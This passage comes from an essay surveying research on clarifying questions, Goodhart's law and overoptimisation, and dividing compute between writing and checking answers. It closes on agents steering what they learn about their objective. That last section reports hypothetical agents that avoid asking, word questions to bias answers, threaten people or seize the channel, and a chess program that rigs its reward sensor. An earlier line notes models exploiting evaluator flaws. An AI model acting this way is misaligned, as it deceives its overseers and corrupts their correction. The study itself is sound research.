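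The assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences on a test of planning household tasks. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking scored about six points lower than the assistant, so the assistant's advantage can't have come from asking more. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, and the extra reasoning didn't make them good at judging when a question would help.

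Both assistants look only one question ahead, so they have the same weakness as trustees who weigh one consultation at a time.

### What the calculations take for granted

Most of these systems assume that people answer honestly, have stable preferences and make random mistakes at a known rate. The standard model uses a number, β, for how reliably someone picks the better option. If two options differ in value by 1, a person with a β of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a person with a β of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. An agent that assumes a β of 2 when the true value is 0.5 will be 98% sure after two matching answers, when it should be 73% sure, so it will stop asking too early. None of these models allows for a patient whose views change because of the interview, or for an agent that would gain from hearing a particular answer.

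Tests with simulated users can hide such errors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried to guard against this by giving their assistant a different model of the user from the one that produced the answers. But a language model still played the user, and it may be easier for one language model to predict another than to predict an impatient person who hasn't decided what they want.

The query cost is also an assumption. Krueger and colleagues use a constant that the agent knows, although they point out that keeping a person on call to answer immediately is itself costly. Dong and colleagues give their assistant a cost per question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set it. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs* mentions user irritation, a cost that nobody can look up. Not knowing the cost can greatly reduce the agent's net gain. In the first two-arm example with ten pulls, a look is worth 1.7. If the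 query cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3, looking nets only 0.15 on average. An agent that knew the cost would look only when it was 0.1, and would net 0.8 on average.

### Who decides how much to ask?

The systems that learn from demonstrations and comparisons don't choose how many to ask for. Bajgar and colleagues stop when the demonstrations run out, and Zhou and Biyik stop after 60 comparisons, so a learner that has already found the best policy keeps asking until it reaches the limit. Their experiments therefore show how to use a fixed number of queries well, but not how many to make.

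Theory offers little help in choosing the number of queries. Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average number PAC-EIG needs to become probably approximately correct. For a 10-by-10 grid with five moves, a discount rate of 0.9 and the same tolerances as in their experiment, their formula gives about nine trillion queries, whereas the weighted variant met the standard within 50.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a way to tell, without assigning probabilities to reward functions, whether an agent has asked enough questions. They take all the reward functions that fit the answers so far and find the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. The agent can stop if that loss is tolerable for the intended use, but someone still has to decide what is tolerable. The charity's trustees could lose 6 with either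 of their original programmes, so they need more information if they can't accept that loss.

The bandit agents and the language-model assistants choose how many questions to ask, but only after someone has set a penalty per question, in the same units as the reward. For an assistant, the penalty represents how much the user's time and patience matter compared with a better result. That tradeoff is part of what the user wants, so an assistant that is unsure what its user values should also be unsure of the penalty, and asking about it already uses up some of the user's patience.

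## How accurate must a measure be, given how hard it will be optimised?

So far the trustees have mostly compared two programmes. Suppose they now invite proposals from other organisations, estimate how much good each would do, and fund the one with the highest score. The scores contain errors, so choosing the highest partly favours overestimates. The harder the trustees search, the more those errors matter. If they search hard enough, the good their funding actually does may stop increasing or even fall, which AI researchers call *overoptimisation*.

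### The winner's score is usually too high

Suppose the proposals are all equally good, and the scoring errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest score goes to the proposal with the largest error in its favour. That error averages 1.54 among 10 proposals and 3.24 among 1,000, so the winner will look much better than it is, even if nobody has tried to mislead the trustees. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

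Real proposals differ in quality. Suppose their true values also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of these values and have a standard deviation of σ. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages m, which is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The winning score among n proposals therefore averages m × √(1 + σ²) above the mean.

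Only part of that lead is real. True values account for a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in the scores, and on average they account for the same fraction of any one proposal's lead. The winner's true value therefore averages

m × √(1 + σ²) × 1/(1 + σ²) = m / √(1 + σ²).

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a more general fraction for errors that may be correlated with the true values. The fraction is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors, and c is the covariance between them.

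The formula gives these average true values for the winner:

| Standard deviation of the errors | 10 proposals | 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 2.90 |

Halving the errors adds 0.29 when there are 10 proposals and 0.61 when there are 1,000, so search and accuracy each make the other more valuable. With the noisier measure, trustees would need about 24 proposals to do as well as they could with 10 and the better measure, and about 28,000 to do as well as they could with 1,000.

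Whether the better measure is worth the effort depends partly on whether that effort grows with the number of proposals. Rewriting a questionnaire takes the same effort for 1,000 proposals as for 10, and the gain is twice as large for 1,000. Interviewing four times as many patients per proposal halves the errors, but takes a hundred times as much effort for 1,000 proposals as for 10. The trustees could score every proposal with little effort and then re-examine only the leaders, though the best split between searching and checking has to be measured case by case.

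Trustees who know how noisy their scores are can correct for the curse by moving each score towards the average. This changes what they expect from the winner, but it can change which proposal wins only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a proposal that scores 3 with an error of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while one that scores 2 with an error of 0.5 has an expected true value of 1.6.

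With normal errors, the winner tends to be worse than measured, but a wider search never lowers its expected true value. The trustees therefore have no reason to limit the search, apart from the effort it takes.

### When some errors are enormous

Under a normal distribution, very large errors hardly ever happen. An error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. Under a *power law*, errors above twice a certain size might be only about six times rarer than errors above that size. The charity could have errors like this if most of its estimates were close but somebody occasionally typed an extra zero.

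*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the extent of this problem depends heavily on how common large errors are. The paper treats a measure as the true value plus an independent error, and examines what happens as an agent keeps only the top-scoring options, and fewer and fewer of them. When true values have an upper limit, the average true value of the selected options rises and then levels off if errors follow an exponential distribution, but rises and then falls if they follow a power law.

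The average true value of the selected options falls because, once the bar for selection is higher than any true value can reach, an option needs a large measurement error to clear it. If errors follow a power law, a slightly larger error is almost as common as a slightly smaller one, so poor options clear the bar nearly as often as good ones. As the bar rises without limit, the selected options become no better on average than a random draw.

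El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for when the fall begins. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the true value across all options, selecting a share smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful. This threshold is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This threshold is approximate. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x to the power of −2.5, one of the cases that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot. The selected options then have the following average true values.

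| Share of options kept | Correlation of 0.99 | Errors half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Top 14% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Top 3% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.67 | 0.79 |

With a correlation of 0.99, the peak comes at about the top 3%, so the rule of thumb is too cautious here. But someone who keeps only the top 0.1% still does worse than someone who keeps the top 14%, even though almost anyone would call the measure excellent.

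The spread of the true values matters too. If some options are extremely good, a very high score may well be accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, the measure becomes almost perfectly correlated with the true value among the top options. When both follow power laws but the errors have the heavier tail, optimisation can still cause harm, though this may require much stronger selection than the rule of thumb predicts. In one of their examples, the predicted threshold is one option in 256, but harm begins only at about one in four million.

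All this assumes that errors are independent of true values. When they aren't, an agent can't judge the danger of optimising a measure from the tail of its errors alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors, and the expected true value falls without limit as selection tightens. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which worse options tend to have larger errors, and the true value falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

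El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a simulated recommendation system whose designers underestimate how quickly users become hooked on what they have already seen. They drew 100,000 possible settings for the system. The designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction, but the setting that scored highest on it produced a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They call this a very simplified example, and they designed it to have a feedback loop. Still, it shows that a reasonable overall correlation gives little assurance that the highest-scoring setting is a good one.

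### Optimising until a limit gets in the way

Overoptimisation doesn't require random errors. Suppose the charity can provide treatment and follow-up care. It has a budget of 12, and each unit of treatment uses 2 while each unit of follow-up uses 1. A unit of either is really worth 1, but the charity's measure counts a unit of follow-up as only 0.4.

The charity starts from nothing and expands in whatever direction raises its measure fastest, which means adding 5 units of treatment for every 2 of follow-up. The budget runs out when it has 5 units of treatment and 2 of follow-up. At that point its measure is 5.8 and the true value is 7. The charity can now raise its measure only by cutting follow-up to pay for more treatment. If it keeps going, it ends with 6 units of treatment and no follow-up, which raises its measure to 6 but lowers the true value to 6.

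*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains overoptimisation geometrically. It represents each way an agent could behave as a point, defined by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. These points form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. As long as the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90 degrees, moving through the interior in the proxy's direction increases both rewards. When the agent reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward. The angle in the charity's case is only 23 degrees.

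Their remedy is a stopping rule for an agent that doesn't know the true reward but can put an upper limit, θ, on the angle. The agent should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the proxy's steepest possible gain).

Below this threshold, continuing would lower at least one reward function within the angle θ of the proxy. In the charity's example, each unit of distance raises the measure by 1.08 until the budget runs out and by 0.09 afterwards. With θ set at 23 degrees, the threshold is 0.42, so the charity should stop when the budget runs out.

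Karwowski and colleagues tested this on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and reward functions. Optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. Their rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops whenever continuing would lower the reward under even one candidate reward function. The loss was smaller for more accurate proxies. The rule's guarantee doesn't hold if θ is too low.

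Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described a similar pattern in language models in 2022. They used one reward function as a "gold standard" in place of the true objective, trained a reward model on it, and optimised a language model against that reward model. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the language model's gold-standard score followed a Goodhart curve, which was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had more training data, so refining the measure made it more tolerant of optimisation.

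Later work cast doubt on the common safeguard of penalising a language model for moving its answers too far from those it gave before. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a 2024 result by Thomas Kwa and colleagues showing that, when rewards have heavy tails, some way of behaving will always have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward. A model could achieve this by occasionally giving an enormously overrated answer and otherwise behaving normally. Newer AI systems also sometimes exploit flaws in their evaluators, which makes very large errors more likely.

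### What a measure leaves out

A proxy can also omit something that matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which an agent has limited resources, every feature takes resources to provide, and the proxy covers only some of the features that matter. An agent that maximises the proxy must push every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because otherwise it could move resources from that feature to one the proxy counts.

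That isn't necessarily bad, because the omitted features may hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a technical condition under which the true value eventually falls. Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because it guarantees a fall only if the omitted features can drop low enough, and too strong, because it rules out any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible outcome has more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is stronger and holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and reducing it to the minimum would leave the agent worse off than now, whatever else the agent gained. Maximising the proxy is then eventually worse than doing nothing.

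Suppose the charity's measure ignores follow-up care completely. The charity would do best to spend its whole budget on 12 units of follow-up, for a true value of 12, so Minimal Balance holds. If it now provides 5 units of treatment and 2 of follow-up, Actual Balance holds too, because without follow-up it can reach a true value of at most 6, less than its current 7. But if it now provides only 3 units of treatment and 2 of follow-up, maximising the same measure raises the true value from 5 to 6, so a bad measure can still improve on a poor starting point.

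Neth's results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there, so a moderate amount of optimisation may be fine even when both conditions hold. Trying to do well on several proxies at once can help, but Neth points out that they may all omit the same feature. If nobody has found a way to measure patients' loneliness, adding more measures of their physical health won't protect them from it.

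### How much information would a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy must reflect the true objective if a very capable agent will maximise the proxy. They measure this as the mutual information, in bits, between the true and proxy reward functions. This is a lower limit on how much the designer must communicate, whether through code, examples or people's choices between outcomes.

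Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the objective achieves little but does little damage. An untrained robot, for instance, will probably fall over. An agent that knows the world well but maximises an unrelated objective may rearrange everything people care about. They assume that the second agent usually does much worse than the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, v, between the two baselines.

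Their main theorem gives the minimum information a proxy needs if the agent is to reach the threshold on average:

information ≥ (1/p) × [ v × log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ].

Here q is the value of competently pursuing the best unrelated objective, plus an allowance for how much that value varies. The bracket is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The other factor, p, is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the designer can't describe only one good outcome, because the agent probably won't be able to achieve it. The proxy has to specify good alternatives for roughly 1/p different circumstances.

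If v is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bracket is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent might instead need millions or billions of terabytes, partly because describing a single outcome could take terabytes. But the designer only has to distinguish safe outcomes from unsafe ones. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes about 10 bits, however long a full description would be. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is extraordinarily small, which may be true but which the theorem doesn't establish.

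The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can attain it. But people who learn that patients dislike one kind of pain can usually guess that they will dislike another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with the same value throughout each group, but they still assume that learning about one group reveals nothing about the rest. Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. An agent that could ask questions later might need much less information at the start, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as a possible way round the problem.

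They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. It concerns an agent that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from uninformed behaviour),

where a larger λ means stronger optimisation. Ortega and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to describe an agent with limited capacity to think. However few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some value of λ with which the agent does better than any uninformed agent. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. A very limited agent can therefore benefit from a proxy that would be disastrous if a capable agent maximised it. The theorem proves only that such a combination exists. The designer still has to find it, and the improvement may be tiny.

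### Refine the measure or optimise it less?

An agent with an inaccurate measure can improve it or rely on it less. Neth compares the effort of finding and maximising the true objective with the *ideal proxy loss*, which is how much more true value the agent would get by maximising the true objective than by maximising the proxy. For the charity that is 12 − 6 = 6, so on this comparison it should be willing to give up as much as 6 to find the right measure. But it could also keep the old measure and stop when the budget runs out, for a true value of 7, so refinement would add only 12 − 7 = 5. An agent that can stop early should therefore give up less for a better measure.

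Optimising less hard can even be better than refining the measure. Suppose the trustees have 1,000 proposals and use the earlier measure with power-law errors and a correlation of 0.99. If they fund the top scorer, they can expect a true value of about 0.83. Halving the errors raises this to about 0.92. Keeping the old measure and choosing at random from the top 30 raises it to 0.97, without paying for any research.

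The same restraint would be a mistake if the errors were normally distributed. When errors and true values both have a standard deviation of 1, choosing at random from the top 30 lowers the expected true value from 2.29 to 1.60. So the trustees need to know whether their measure is occasionally wildly wrong, which they can't tell from its overall correlation. Checking how a few dozen past winners turned out might help more than making every score slightly more precise.

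Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, because that would require a formal description of what people want, and nobody has one. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation anyway, by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent. They consider harmful overoptimisation a plausible default, because an AI system's behaviour can go wrong in many ways that its objective doesn't cover. This is a good reason for caution, but developers who don't know where optimisation becomes harmful also can't tell whether a given limit is strict enough. The limit may also give up a lot of benefit unnecessarily, as Karwowski and colleagues' rule often did.

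Neth describes a less demanding approach called "chill optimization". The agent optimises the best proxy it has, stops if things start to get worse, and then looks for a better proxy. It only needs to know whether the true value is rising or falling, not by how much. This suits a charity that hears from its patients every month. It is less suitable when harm takes years to appear or can't be undone. Neth notes that with an AI system, the approach also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

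Karwowski and colleagues combine refinement with restraint more formally. Their agent optimises a rough proxy until the stopping rule would halt it, asks for a more accurate proxy with a smaller θ, then continues. They prove that this process reaches the best behaviour for the true reward, provided the agent can keep getting better proxies with no limit on their accuracy. The agent also refines its proxy only when it needs to. While the charity still had money left, even its poor measure led to more of both kinds of care. It needed a better estimate of the value of follow-up only when it had to give up some follow-up.

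An agent might also decide for itself to limit how hard it optimises. It can treat "search through a million plans and carry out the one that scores highest" as a plan, and score that. If it knows that its scores are sometimes badly wrong, it can foresee that such a search will probably pick a plan with a mistaken score, so it will give the search a low score and search less widely. On this view, an agent can use its measure while distrusting it, because it is trying to achieve its true objective rather than a high score. It would therefore willingly adopt a new measure that it expected to be closer to that objective.

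One could reply by asking what the agent is improving its measure towards. People have no description of their ideal values to compare their judgements with. They were trying to improve their judgement long before any philosopher proposed such an ideal, and someone who adopts one may later reject it.

Dewey's test requires no such ideal. People act on a judgement and see whether the results seem as good as they expected. They can also look for patterns in their own and others' mistakes without knowing what a perfect judge would say. The trustees could record what they expect from each grant and compare that with the results a year later. But if they never hear from the patients who lost their follow-up care, they will probably be as pleased with the grant then as when they made it.

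## How should computation be divided between producing answers and checking them?

A language model with a fixed amount of computation for a maths problem can use it to write more candidate answers or to check each candidate more carefully. The checker's verdict is the proxy, a correct answer is the true objective, and extra checking refines the proxy. Researchers who already know the correct answers can measure how well each division of the computation works, but nobody can do this for the charity.

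### Counting solutions and checks

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a computation budget. In *majority voting*, the model solves the problem many times and submits the most common answer. In the other method, the same model also checks each solution several times, working through it step by step and ending each check with a verdict. It then submits the solution with the highest average score.

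If the model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, it uses

C = S × (1 + λV)

units of computation. One unit is the computation needed to write one solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Majority voting has a V of 0. Singhi and colleagues trained some models specifically to check, and those models had a λ of 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each therefore used as much computation as 520 unchecked solutions.

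Earlier comparisons of checking with majority voting had left out the computation used for checking. On 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, could match majority voting with a quarter as many solutions if it checked each one 32 times. But once Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, the checking method needed eight times as much computation as voting to match it. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so the checking method overtook it when given enough computation. They found the same pattern with other models and with harder problems from the AIME competition.

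| Model and problems | Computation to match voting | Best improvement over voting | Computation for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | almost 100% | 256 times |

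Checking helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, but a good checker can pick out a correct answer that the model found only once. A model trained to check needed as little as a sixteenth of the computation that an untrained one needed for the same result. But a small amount of checking can be worth nothing, like the charity's second consultation. A few checks per solution achieved little, and most of the good results took at least 32.

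### How the best split changes with the budget

Singhi and colleagues then looked for the best combination of S and V at each budget. They first fixed the number of solutions, increased the number of checks, and plotted the success rate against total computation. They repeated this for other numbers of solutions and smoothed the curves. For each budget, they noted which number of solutions gave the highest success rate, and they fitted a power law to those numbers. They found the best number of checks in the same way. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were

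S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39.

With ten times the budget, the model should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. The scaling exponents for solutions and for checks per solution were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. In all three cases, both quantities grow with the budget, but the number of solutions grows faster.

A model can increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution and still devote a growing share of its budget to checking. V is the number of checks per solution, so the total number of checks is S × V, which for Llama-3.1-8B grows as C^0.96, almost in proportion to the budget. Checking takes up a share λV / (1 + λV) of the computation. With a λ of 2, that share is 80% at two checks per solution, 94% at eight and 98% at 32.

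The exponents come from three models, all much weaker than today's best, on one set of problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) turned the Llama-3.1-8B exponents into a fixed rule. The rule came within 0.05 percentage points of the best possible split on another set of maths problems, but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Iyengar's own method measures the model and its checkers on sample problems with known answers, then chooses a split for new ones. It came within 0.06 points of the best split on both sets, so measuring seems safer than carrying exponents from one task to another.

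### A bigger writer or a bigger checker?

Singhi and colleagues used the same model to write answers and to check them. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared using a small model to write and a large one to check with using a large model to write and a small one to check. Their checking models score partial answers, so the search can drop a bad start before the writing model finishes the answer.

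The better pair depended on the search method. With *beam search*, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial answers, the large writer with the small checker did clearly better, especially on hard problems. With a search that develops several separate branches, the small writer with the large checker generally was more accurate or gained more from extra samples on hard problems. On the easiest problems, the small writer was often good enough. A small checker limited how much the large writer could gain from extra samples, particularly on hard problems.

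Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of samples, which favours the large writer. Their formula counts a writer's computation for every token (roughly a word or part of a word), but a checker's only once per score. With models of 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and steps of 50 tokens, a large writer with a small checker would use about four times as much computation per sample as a small writer with a large checker. Some of the large writer's advantage in beam search may come from this extra computation.

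Chen and colleagues also varied how often the checker stepped in. A strong 7-billion-parameter writer got about 88% of MATH problems right when the checker scored every third step. When the checker scored every step, the writer needed four times as much computation to reach 87.5%. Harder MATH problems called for more frequent checks, but on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks tended to work better at medium and large budgets. The researchers suggest that broader exploration may help more on AIME, or that the checker's scores may be less useful there. If the second explanation is right, harder problems justify more frequent checks only if the checker can still judge the work.

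### When the checker accepts wrong answers

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide attempts among many problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving it. A fourth attempt adds about 11 percentage points when p is 25%, 1 point when p is 1%, and 0.1 points when p is 90%. With a small budget, the best plan gives few attempts to nearly hopeless problems, unlike a common rule that gives harder problems more attempts.

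An agent with a checker can stop working on a problem once the checker accepts an answer. Bae tested this with Pythia-1.4B, whose attempts at MATH problems succeeded 1.3% of the time on average. With a perfect checker and an average of 16 attempts per problem, cycling through the unsolved problems solved 14% of the set. A policy that used a related model's past results to favour promising problems solved about 27%. Without such information, no policy Bae tested did noticeably better than cycling.

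Bae then made the checker accept some wrong answers. The table shows the informed policy's lead over taking turns, in percentage points of problems solved, from a separate set of runs.

| Model and problems | Average success per attempt | No false acceptances | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 11.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B, MATH | 1.9% | 11.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
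| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, coding | 2.1% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

At a false acceptance rate of 5%, the gain almost disappears. An accepted problem leaves the queue even if the answer is wrong, and a checker with this error rate will accept an answer to a problem the agent can't solve after 20 attempts on average. With 16 attempts per problem and some problems finishing early, either policy gets an accepted answer to nearly every problem before the budget runs out, so the order in which it tries them hardly matters. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did little harm, because the agent could try those problems again.

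False acceptances matter most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts all 500 plus 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If only 10 are correct, it accepts all 10 plus about 50 wrong ones, so only about 17% are correct.

Writing more candidates can't raise that 17%. Iyengar gives the exact chance of submitting a correct answer when a system picks at random among the accepted ones:

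(pt / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = pt + f(1 − p).

Here N is the number of candidates, p is the chance that a candidate is correct, t is the chance that the checker accepts a correct one, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If p is 1%, t is 100% and N is 100, the system succeeds 63% of the time when f is 0, 44% when f is 1%, and 17% when f is 5%. Reducing f from 5% to 1% therefore raises the success rate by 27 percentage points. If half the candidates were correct, the same reduction would raise it by only 4. As with the charity's proposals, the value of a more accurate measure depends on what the agent is choosing from.

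More checking doesn't always reduce false acceptances, because checkers can share the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges and found that a third of wrong maths answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so an accepted answer was slightly less likely to be correct. On science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls cut wrong acceptances by a quarter. With 64 candidates, this raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

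The same checker can also become less reliable when a stronger model produces the answers. The standard tests for a set of programming problems accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Developers should therefore remeasure the best split between producing and checking answers for each new model.

### Who chooses the split?

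For problems with known answers, researchers can measure how much checking is best. The best amount depends on how much computation is available, how hard the problems are and how good the checker is. Singhi and colleagues found the best splits by trying many combinations and comparing the results with an answer key, which a model working on a new problem doesn't have.

Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, let the split vary from problem to problem. Their system gives every draft a cheap score and then decides which drafts deserve an expensive check. If it knew how likely a draft with each score was to pass, the best rule would be to check a draft only when its chance exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

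(cost of a check) × (average of max(h − τ, 0)) = τ × (cost of a draft),

where h is a draft's chance of passing. Suppose a draft costs 1 and a check costs 10. Half the drafts have high scores and a 40% chance of passing, and the rest have a 5% chance. The threshold is then one third, so the system should check only the high-scoring drafts. It will pay 30 on average to find a correct answer, compared with about 49 if it checks every draft. Checking the low-scoring drafts would be worthwhile only if a check cost less than about 0.29.

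The system doesn't know these chances, so it starts with a few drafts, checks the highest-scoring ones, and increases the number of drafts and checks until a draft passes. Among fixed splits that always succeeded, the most efficient used 2.9 times as much computation as the system on maths problems and 5.5 times as much on coding problems. With the system's average amount of computation, the best fixed split succeeded in only 74% of maths trials and 88% of coding trials. But Dughmi and colleagues tested only problems for which the model had produced at least one correct answer, and their system would never stop on an impossible problem. They also assumed that the compute-intensive check is always right.

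An agent can also learn how to split its budget. *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to choose between drafting new versions of an AI agent and running the remaining checks on existing versions. The policy estimates how much confirmed improvement the remaining budget could still produce. It can choose checks in bundles, because a single check may have no value until the others are done. In a battery-modelling task, choosing checks in bundles raised the average improvement from 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points while using 6% fewer tokens.

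This policy sets how much to check, but it can't change the evaluator or the total budget. Xu and colleagues fixed in advance what counts as passing, as an answer key does for a maths problem. The charity's trustees could record how many hours they spend finding proposals and how many checking them. To estimate their false acceptance rate, they would have to follow up the grants they approved and count the failures, but trustees who still disagree about life and health would count different grants as failures.

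## When does an agent gain by avoiding or steering what it learns about its objective?

When an agent is still learning its objective, its actions may affect which objective it ends up with, whereas a model taking a maths test can't change the answer key by what it writes. If the agent also judges its plans by that final objective, it can score well by arranging to learn an easy one, or by never learning a hard one.

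### Cake or death

The standard example is named after a routine by the comedian Eddie Izzard. *Cake, or death!*, an early online post about the problem, describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake people cakes or kill them. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Under one objective, each cake is worth 1 and deaths are worth nothing, while under the other, each death is worth 1 and cakes are worth nothing. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer which objective is right. Asking carries no penalty, and the answer will settle the question.

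If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a cake. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear either answer and will act on the one it hears. A badly designed agent scores those later actions using the expected values it has before asking. Asking then appears to be worth (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

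This calculation leaves out what the agent would learn. If the programmer says "cake", baking a cake is worth 1, and if the programmer says "death", three deaths are worth 3. Asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the agent should ask. The charity's trustees would make the same mistake if they went on valuing both programmes at 6 whatever they learned. They would then see no value in fully knowing their objective, although that knowledge is worth 3.

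This agent has real doubts about its objective and accepts the programmer's answer as the truth, so its present values are not the right standard. They would be if the answer merely changed the agent's values, as a month with patients might change the trustees' values.

Even after the calculation is corrected, the agent can have a reason to avoid the question. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) supposes that the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but that its values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. Staying silent leads to three deaths, worth 1.5 under its evenly split values, so it stays silent. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, asking would be worth 3 and silence 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear an answer it already knows.

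Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*, where an agent's present values influence which values it acquires. The agent could ask people a question when they are tired, or word it to make a particular answer likely. If it generalises from simple cases, it could choose which cases it learns from. People tend to judge pulling a lever to divert a train onto one person differently from pushing someone in front of it, so an agent could ask about whichever version supports the rule it prefers. A more capable agent might threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

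*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works through a case of this last kind. (*Wireheading* means tampering with one's own reward signal.) A chess program learns its goal from a reward sensor. It assigns a probability of two thirds to a goal under which losing is worth −1, and one third to a goal under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Losing is therefore worth −1/3 on average, so the program should avoid it. But if the program loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report 1, the evidence fits only the second goal, and under that goal it has scored 1.

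### Would a fuller description of the world help?

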